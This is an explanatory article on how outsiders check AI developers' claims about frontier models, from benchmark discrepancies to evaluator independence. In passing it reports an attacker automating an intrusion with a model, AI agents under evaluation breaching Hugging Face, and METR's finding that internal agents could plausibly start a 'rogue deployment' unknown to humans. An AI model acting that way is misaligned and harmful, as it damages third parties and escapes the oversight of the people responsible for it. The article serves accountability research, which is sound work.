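# Checking AI developers' public statements about frontier models against independent evidence

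## What AI developers disclose and who relies on it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write, program, analyse images and work through long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. Most public knowledge of what these models can do, what they cost and how they fail starts with statements by the same companies. A self-disclosure is a public statement by an AI developer about its own models, tests, resources or conduct. Outsiders check self-disclosures against evidence from other sources, such as a second run of the same test, a cost estimate based on the chips used, a safety evaluation by another organisation or a journalist's account of an incident.

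The people who check developers' statements fall roughly into two groups. Evaluators test models or examine a developer's practices directly. Assessors weigh the evidence for governments or the public, usually without testing anything themselves. For example, a scientist drafting a chapter of an international assessment has to decide what to say about a number from a company's own web page.

### The documents

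Developers usually announce a new model in a launch post, a web page that presents the model and its benchmark scores. The Chinese company ByteDance published one for its model Doubao 1.5-pro in 2025. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking. A model's score depends on which checkpoint was tested and which harness was used. A checkpoint is one of the many versions of a model that developers save during training. The harness is the software, tools and instructions through which the model takes the test.

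A test score is a first-party result if the developer ran the test and a third-party result if anyone else did. The two can differ even if nobody misreported anything. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, third parties have reportedly used extra software around some models to bring out more hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured.

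System cards are longer documents in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model and what limitations they found. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, includes an admission of uncertainty about Opus 4. Anthropic released that model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards that its policy reserves for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Its tests had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but the company wrote that it could not rule out that further testing would do so.

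A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A safety framework report applies the policy to one model. Google DeepMind issued such a report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and outside researchers have cited it in *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for how models refuse dangerous requests in biology.

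Incident reports cover what happened after release, or sometimes during testing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a computer intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. Technical papers, such as DeepSeek's on its V3.2 model (2025), resemble ordinary scientific papers, with named researchers explaining a model's design and training. Securities filings differ most from the other disclosures, and a false statement in one can bring legal liability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has to report its capital spending to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the total covers all its buildings and equipment, not only those for AI.

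Securities law has long required listed companies to make such filings. Launch posts and technical papers remain voluntary. Safety documents were also voluntary for most of their history, but that is changing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act places transparency and safety obligations on developers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply. The code had more than two dozen signatories by December 2025. Developers do not always have to publish what they report to an authority, so an assessor may see less of the new material than a regulator does.

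### What only the developer has

Outsiders can do little with most leading models beyond sending in questions and reading the answers. The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and make up the model itself, stay on the company's computers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, describes what is open in a proprietary model as "nothing substantial". Some developers release their weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware adapt the model or run a benchmark on the exact checkpoint released. They still cannot reproduce the model, because the developer does not release the training data and much else.

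Logs matter more for incidents. They record training runs, internal tests, users' conversations and the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). An outsider has no obvious way to recompute Anthropic's 80–90% figure, because the conversations between the attacker and the model are in Anthropic's logs. A victim's records might show the intrusion, but not how the attacker divided the work with the model. Bengio and colleagues report a similar difficulty in studying attackers' adoption of AI generally. The evidence comes mainly from incident reports and security companies' threat intelligence, which rarely allow a confident judgement about how much of a trend is due to AI.

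Leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than those they sell, according to Bengio and colleagues, and nobody outside the companies has used these internal systems. Researchers in most sciences can try to replicate a doubtful result, but almost nobody except a developer's competitors can afford to build an equivalent model. Developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

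Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Publishing details of training data can give away intellectual property or help an attacker, and detailed results from testing a model's biological weapons capabilities may themselves be dangerous. But withholding details of training data can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, as Bengio and colleagues point out. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's reasons are good or bad.

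### The International AI Safety Report

Two international assessments have to work with this material. The older one began with the AI safety summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Its second edition, published in February 2026, synthesises existing research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, over 100 experts contributed, and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations formed its advisory panel. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the independent writing team had full discretion over the content.

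Bengio and colleagues name "information asymmetries" as one of four categories of difficulty in managing AI risk. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up in development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this information private. There are few outside assessments of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, partly because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. There is also no established way to validate, before a release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. An earlier study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had fulfilled their voluntary commitments unevenly.

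They also use an asterisk to mark every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half its authors at such a company. Readers can therefore see how much of the evidence cited for a finding came from industry.

The section on biological and chemical weapons relies a good deal on company sources. One of its main findings is that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not exclude that the models would help novices make weapons. All five references for this finding have the asterisk that marks company sources, which is reasonable because only the company can explain why it took a precaution. A chart in the same section shows the best models approaching or passing expert level on a range of benchmarks that resemble steps in weapons development. Its sources are documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though in principle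 somebody else could have produced these scores.

The evidence on "uplift" is thinner still. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and how well they do it with, say, only the internet. In the one reported in Anthropic's Opus 4 system card, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, generally not statistically significant, but they had few and perhaps unrepresentative participants and tested models that soon became outdated. Bengio and colleagues also cite one result from outside the companies, in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. So at the end of 2025, when their evidence stops, the claim that models have dangerous biological knowledge had independent support. The claim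 that a novice could do much more with a model than without one relied heavily on Anthropic's own experiment, and Bengio and colleagues ask for larger studies before anyone treats it as confirmed.

The asterisks show only who wrote a document, and a university paper may repeat a developer's figure without checking it. An assessor who counts only the starred references will underestimate how much of the information came from the companies.

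### The UN scientific panel

The newer assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their mandate is to document scientific evidence and disagreement, not to prescribe policy. They published their *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the report's web page, the panel's next annual report is to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

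The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is blunter than Bengio and colleagues about evidence from developers. Its members write that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluations themselves, and that, apart from some legally mandated disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without rigorous independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, they conclude, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". They add that developers also define the risk thresholds at which they restrict a model, with no standard evaluation or external verification. The references for that passage are almost all developers' own documents: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and two Anthropic publications from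 April 2026 about its Claude Mythos Preview model and a related project.

The panel relies mostly on intermediaries for data on what models can do. It takes scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The best models answered around 95% of the questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. Epoch AI is also the source for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and for the capital spending of five large technology companies, which the panel puts at roughly $150 billion in 2023 and a projected $770 billion in 2026. Using an intermediary helps most when it ran the test itself. If it only collected figures that companies had published, the assessor is still relying indirectly on self-disclosure.

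Some figures reach readers from developers without a meaningful intermediary. The panel writes that developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code. "Reportedly" is appropriate because only someone with access to a company's code could count the share, and two companies may count it differently. Yet the figure supports a serious argument, that AI is starting to speed up its own development and so becoming harder to control. Unlike Bengio and colleagues, the panel does not mark industry sources in its reference list, so readers have to look up each source to find out where a claim began.

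The two assessments are not fully independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both members of the UN panel, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the passage about developer goodwill cites that report. The assessments are probably right that outsiders see too little, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be.

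The panel also issues shorter briefs on particular subjects. The first, in September 2026, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the case as misaligned goals at work in a real system rather than a laboratory, and says it was not an isolated observation. Such an event starts inside a company's test environment, and the company owns many of the records needed to establish what the agents did. Assessors now have only weeks to judge conduct as well as scores.

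### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observed that people who board an aeroplane rely for their safety on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. AI companies at the time were publishing ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the companies acted on them. The paper, several of whose authors worked at OpenAI and Google, proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. Verifying such a claim does not require mathematical proof.

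Most of their paper describes institutional, software and hardware mechanisms that would make such claims possible. The institutional mechanisms include third-party audits and the sharing of incidents, and the software mechanisms include audit trails that record how developers built and deployed a system. One of the ten recommendations was that at least one laboratory should measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail, so that claims about computing power would be easier to compare. In a footnote, the authors cautioned that not all important claims can be verified, and that even where verification is possible, governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

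## Which claims outsiders can check, and what counts as a discrepancy

A claim is checkable if an outsider could find it to be false. It has to be precise enough that some possible result would contradict it, and someone other than the developer needs access to whatever it describes. "Our assistant is wise" is too vague for any result to contradict. "Our next model scores 82% on our private test" is precise, but outsiders can't check it until the company shares the model and the test.

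Brundage and colleagues listed some typical promises by AI developers. One was to follow the data usage protocols the company had specified, which an auditor could check against the company's records. Another, broader one was to act in a way that aligns with society's interests. Reasonable people could read the same records and disagree about whether a company had kept that promise.

Developers sometimes cite a precise score in support of a vague claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, separates criteria, such as arithmetic accuracy, which a test can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which are too abstract for that. A good arithmetic score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but is weak evidence that the model is intelligent. The guide's main example is the science benchmark GPQA, whose scores are often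 used to support claims about reasoning in general. An outsider who re-runs GPQA and gets the company's number has confirmed the score, but not the broader claim about reasoning.

Safety claims have a similar problem. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, distinguish descriptive claims, such as a score, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a developer states that outside testers found no increase in weapons risk above a threshold. To evaluate that statement, a reader would need the test protocol, the scope of the test set, the threshold, and the reasons for the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues say developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons. They also argue that the claims with the most serious consequences are usually the least reproducible,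 though this is a judgement in a position paper rather than a count. Claude Mythos Preview is a good example from the paper. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for it, and two British bodies published their own evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied heavily on internal methods.

Some outsiders also have more access than others. A government institute with a confidentiality agreement may be able to check a claim that a journalist cannot. So it helps to ask which outsiders could check a claim, as well as whether any could.

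### What the claim is about

Claims about a released model are the easiest to check, since anyone can send it questions and mark the answers. But McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that outsiders may be unable to replicate the results in even a very detailed report, because the developer may have used private versions of the model, private software or private tests.

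Outside evidence about an unreleased model can come only from evaluators to whom the developer gives access. Other outsiders may be able to check the developer's claims once the model is released, if the developer releases the same checkpoint it tested.

Outsiders can't rerun a past event, so to check a claim about one they need traces it left outside the company, such as a victim's logs, another firm's records, court documents or the memories of people who were there. An intrusion into somebody else's computers usually leaves such traces, but an experiment that went wrong without affecting anything outside the company may leave only the staff's memories and the company's own files.

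Claims about quantities are often easier to check than they look. Brundage and colleagues noted that a chip can perform only a finite, known number of operations per second, and that chips are physical objects which people can count, track and inspect. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and trains a model for 90 days. The training compute cannot exceed 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds, or about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider with these figures could tell that a claim of 10²⁷ operations was false without seeing inside the data centre. Data and code have no such limit, because copying them takes almost no resources.

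Outsiders can't check a plan when a company announces it, but the company's later conduct may show whether it followed through. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. However, the scores are based on public disclosures, so a company that protects its weights well without disclosing how would also score zero. The study recommends that companies publish verifiable information about how they meet their commitments.

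Claims about motives are the hardest to check. A developer may say it delayed a model for safety reasons when the model was also behind schedule, and either explanation would fit the delay. Internal messages or testimony could help decide between them. Without those, an assessor can report what the company did and what reason it gave.

### How many published claims pass

In *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury used a six-field reproducibility rubric to assess whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it, and found 21% of the claims, or about 13, directly verifiable.

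Attempts to check claims failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, outsiders lacked access to the relevant evaluation context, or the developer had not fully specified the test protocol. A company might, for example, name a benchmark and a score without saying how many attempts the model got. An outsider can then run the benchmark, but if the result is different, they cannot tell whether the company's number was wrong. Developers could easily fix the wording and the protocols by writing more carefully. Access is harder to fix because some of what outsiders would need is secret or dangerous.

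The 21% is a rough figure from what Chaudhury calls a proof of concept. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%, and claims from the same document probably share faults, which widens the range. The audit looked only at what developers had released with each claim and excluded evidence such as chip sales or a victim's logs, so the other 79% may still be true, and outsiders may be able to check some of them by other means.

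Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a similarly named ICML paper, gives a higher figure. It rated 412 claims on a three-point scale and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the lowest share well supported, at 26.3%. The claims came from 68 model cards on the Hugging Face platform and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, so the sample was not limited to what leading developers write about themselves. A claim can also have decent support without enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, so the two percentages are compatible. Most claims fell short in both audits. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger collection and found that 96.5% of result records lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

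### Three model reports and the STREAM standard

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, and its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the elicitation methods (how testers tried to draw out the model's full ability) and the performance of human experts. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

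Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 (OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro) with the standard, which came out after all three. For most benchmarks, two analysts worked separately, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

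Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven even in part. No company came close to meeting 16 criteria on any single test. OpenAI's best result was 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Three of those gaps directly affect whether anyone can check the results. None of the reports included an example question from a benchmark, which matters most for private tests. The Opus 4 report, for instance, gives results from 33 private questions on bioweapons knowledge, but readers cannot tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts. None described elicitation in full, so a low score might reflect too little effort by the testers rather than a weak model. None stated concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about the model's capabilities.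 Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine into a verdict.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) had made a similar complaint about the same models. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was nearly saturated. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below its threshold, or what results would have put it above. If no score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion, outsiders cannot refute it by repeating the tests.

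Reed and colleagues graded reports against a standard they had helped write, and they accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their marks. The reports they chose were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, or too little for a useful comparison. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so these scores should not be taken to represent reports from late 2026.

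### Training data

Outsiders can use most released models, but this access mostly does not let them check claims about training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why and identifies three gaps in data transparency laws: the required disclosures do not match the laws' aims, nobody enforces the accuracy of the disclosures, and they may not change what companies do.

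Suppose a developer says that it did not train a model on a certain novel. An outsider could ask the model to continue a passage from it. Failure proves little, because a model can memorise a text without producing it on request. A correct continuation suggests that the model was trained on the novel, but it is not conclusive, since researchers have shown that models can complete passages word for word without having trained on them, and the same text may appear in many sources. A model's answers provide no evidence about some other claims, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labelled it.

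Shen and colleagues distinguish whether a developer used the data on its list of training data (precision) from whether the list is complete (recall). Statistical methods can test whether a model was trained on a particular text, but an outsider who suspects that something is missing from the list has to guess what it is before testing for it. A search service that told people whether a given document was in the training set would help, though a regulator would need the data itself to verify the service's answers. No current law requires such a service.

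Vague wording also makes claims harder to check. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Before passing the bill, legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give its size in general ranges. Google's statement under the law says that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which seems hard to disprove. OpenAI's is also short and general. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues consider none of them specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI has sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

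Food labels, which inspired many of these proposals, are far easier to verify because anyone can buy the product and analyse it. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped random sampling. So even a claim that outsiders can easily check may go unchecked if nobody has the money or the duty to check it.

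### Five kinds of difference

When outsiders check a claim, their result often differs from the developer's. The difference is a discrepancy only if chance does not explain it, and even then the developer's statement may be true. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of difference | Example | Test that separates it from the next kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | A developer reports 71% on a 200-question test and an outsider gets 68%. | Repeat both runs several times. A chance gap shrinks towards zero, while a set-up difference remains. |
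| Set-up difference | The developer let the model use a calculator and the outsider did not. | Run the test under the developer's conditions. That closes a set-up gap, but not a gap between figures that measure different things. |
| Scope difference | A developer gives the cost of one training run as $8 million, and an analyst gives the cost of the whole project as $400 million. | Recalculate both figures for the same list of items. If they agree, the gap was one of scope. If the developer also left out something that would change a reader's conclusion, there is an omission. |
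| Omission | A developer reports four safety tests that its model passed and leaves out a fifth that it failed. | Compare each published sentence with the full record. In a pure omission every sentence is true. |
| Misstatement | A developer reports 80% on a test for which its own logs show 60%. | The statement remains false under the developer's own definitions and set-up. |

Outsiders can estimate how much a score varies by chance. If a model's true score on 200 questions is 70%, and its answers vary independently, the standard deviation of one run is at most √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. It is usually smaller, because questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add no variation. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is at most about 4.6 points. A three-point gap is therefore unremarkable, but a fifteen-point gap would need an explanation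 other than chance.

Small tests can also hide a real difference. On the same assumptions, each side might need about 1,800 answers, or nine runs through the 200 questions, before a three-point gap could be clearly distinguished from chance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 claims that a compressed model, which takes up less memory, performs as well as the original. It checked whether the test behind each claim was large enough to detect the difference described as negligible. Several of the claims were probably correct, according to the paper, but a correct claim can still lack support from the test offered for it. Likewise, an outsider who re-runs a test with 50 questions and finds "no significant difference" has done little to confirm the claim.

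Differences in how a test is set up can change scores greatly. The o3 report gave a score of 59% on a virology test for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Both pairs of figures can be right. OpenAI was not ignoring SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. Stein-Perlman gives a more extreme case, in which Google DeepMind raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

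A difference in set-up becomes a misstatement if the developer described the set-up wrongly, for example by reporting one attempt when the model had ten. Outsiders can discover this only if the developer described the set-up at all, which is one reason the incomplete protocols in Chaudhury's audit matter so much.

Rerunning a test can't resolve a difference in scope, because the two figures measure different things. Shen and colleagues note that the size of a training dataset allows a rough estimate of the computing power used to train a model. It doesn't reveal the total resources used to develop the model, because developers train many versions and may release only the last. If an assessor treats the smaller figure as the total for the whole project, the mistake is the assessor's, unless the developer's wording suggested that reading.

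Only a misstatement implies that the developer published something false. In the other cases, each party may have correctly described what it measured. A misstatement may also be an accident, such as copying the wrong number from a spreadsheet, and test results alone rarely show whether the company meant to deceive.

Omissions can mislead just as badly. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test. Nothing in the company's comparison was false, but readers would probably have worried more if it had included the expert scores.

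Selecting which results to publish has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions of a model on the 200-question test, each with a true score of 70%, and publishes only the highest result. If chance moves each score by the full 3.2 points, the best of the ten will average about 75%. Although that score is real, it misleads a reader who does not know about the other nine as much as adding about five points to the true score would.

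Omissions are also harder to find, because there is no sentence to test. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The IAEA (2013), the international nuclear inspectorate, describes a duty to verify both the "correctness and completeness" of what states declare. If inspectors visited only the sites a state declared, they could find every entry accurate and still miss a weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA uncovered a covert programme in Iraq in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed the need to verify completeness (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). Inspectors have a legal right to look for what a state has left out, but most people who check AI developers' statements have to rely on leaks, lawsuits or a second set of tests.

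Some omissions are justified, such as leaving out a detail that would help someone build a weapon. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers still cannot check the result, but they know that something is missing and who has seen it.

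## What makes a source independent of the developer

When a developer shows a sensitive result to an outside evaluator but not to the public, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. How far they can rely on it depends on how much influence the developer has over the evaluator. The developer may pay the evaluator, choose it, grant or withdraw its access, supply its data, or control what it publishes. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

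Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work, but it supplied the data and had the right to redact non-public information from the published result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. An assessor could therefore correctly call METR financially independent of Anthropic but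 be unable to check METR's main finding.

### Payment and selection

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations, individuals and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Companies do give it a lot of free model usage, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. If a company stopped providing free usage, METR would have to find money to pay for it or run fewer tests.

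Some evaluators take money from the developers they evaluate. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the company, was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, according to Stan's article in The Next Web, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in its announcement that evaluation should not work this way. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One contract may not make a firm as large as Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but Faculty still has a reason to want the contract renewed. Developers can also pay for the tests themselves, as OpenAI did when it funded the FrontierMath benchmark.

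Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. This selection can bias the results even if every candidate is honest. If five competent teams would reach somewhat different conclusions from the same evidence, a company that knows their earlier work can pick the team most likely to be reassuring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs.

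Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and answers the title's question with a flat no. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to step aside under the same rules. But the field is small, and many of the people who know enough to evaluate a frontier developer have friends or former colleagues at one. Excluding them all would reduce these ties but also leave evaluators with less expertise.

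### Access and data

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Both companies had released the weights, so METR needed no permission and nobody could stop the work halfway.

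An uninvited evaluator has this kind of independence but sees only what the public can see. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public facts such as how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. No outsider could have studied that question using released models alone. But only the companies could tell METR how they used their models internally, so METR relied on the organisations it was assessing for those facts.

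A developer can also withdraw access that it gave by invitation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, as Gyges points out. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may soften a finding without being asked, and readers would have no way of knowing.

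METR's case offers some evidence against such softening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is mild, but it concerns a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

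An evaluator with good access may still get all its data from the developer. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR had earlier used its own tasks to estimate how long a software task Claude models could complete. If Anthropic had given it a wrong figure, METR might have noticed a conflict with those estimates, but it had no similar check on claims about the company's internal procedures. METR tries to indicate where non-public evidence affected its conclusions, so an assessor can separate the support that came from Anthropic from the support that didn't.

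METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A careful reader can find weak arguments and contradictions in such material, but would find it much harder to discover an experiment that nobody wrote down.

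OpenAI divides the work differently. It coordinated outside tests of GPT-5, its 2025 model, in areas such as deception and offensive hacking. It describes the independent laboratory work it commissions as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular capability. The teams therefore produce their own data, though OpenAI has a say in which capabilities they examine.

### Control over publication

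In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch them work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

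Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. It kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

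On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded evaluators, which it calls assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

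The loss of the veto matters more than it may seem, because under a veto readers see only the reviews that the company lets through. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication process. This is reassuring about that review, but less so about reviews in general. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the two worst, the reviewers who wrote the other eight could all truthfully state that the company had redacted nothing.

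Readers can at least know that a report was redacted if the evaluator is allowed to say so. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It used that right in November, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies in most industries protect trade secrets, and here there is also a safety reason, since a rival that learned how to speed up its research might take less care with the result. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR's assessment is a clear example, because METR wanted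 to know how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why, which a competitor would also like to know.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to leaving such matters to evaluators' private judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, several weeks before the redacted assessment appeared. The science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can apply established rules to confidential accounts, but Cotra argues that people still working out the rules for AI cannot develop safety standards without seeing the evidence.

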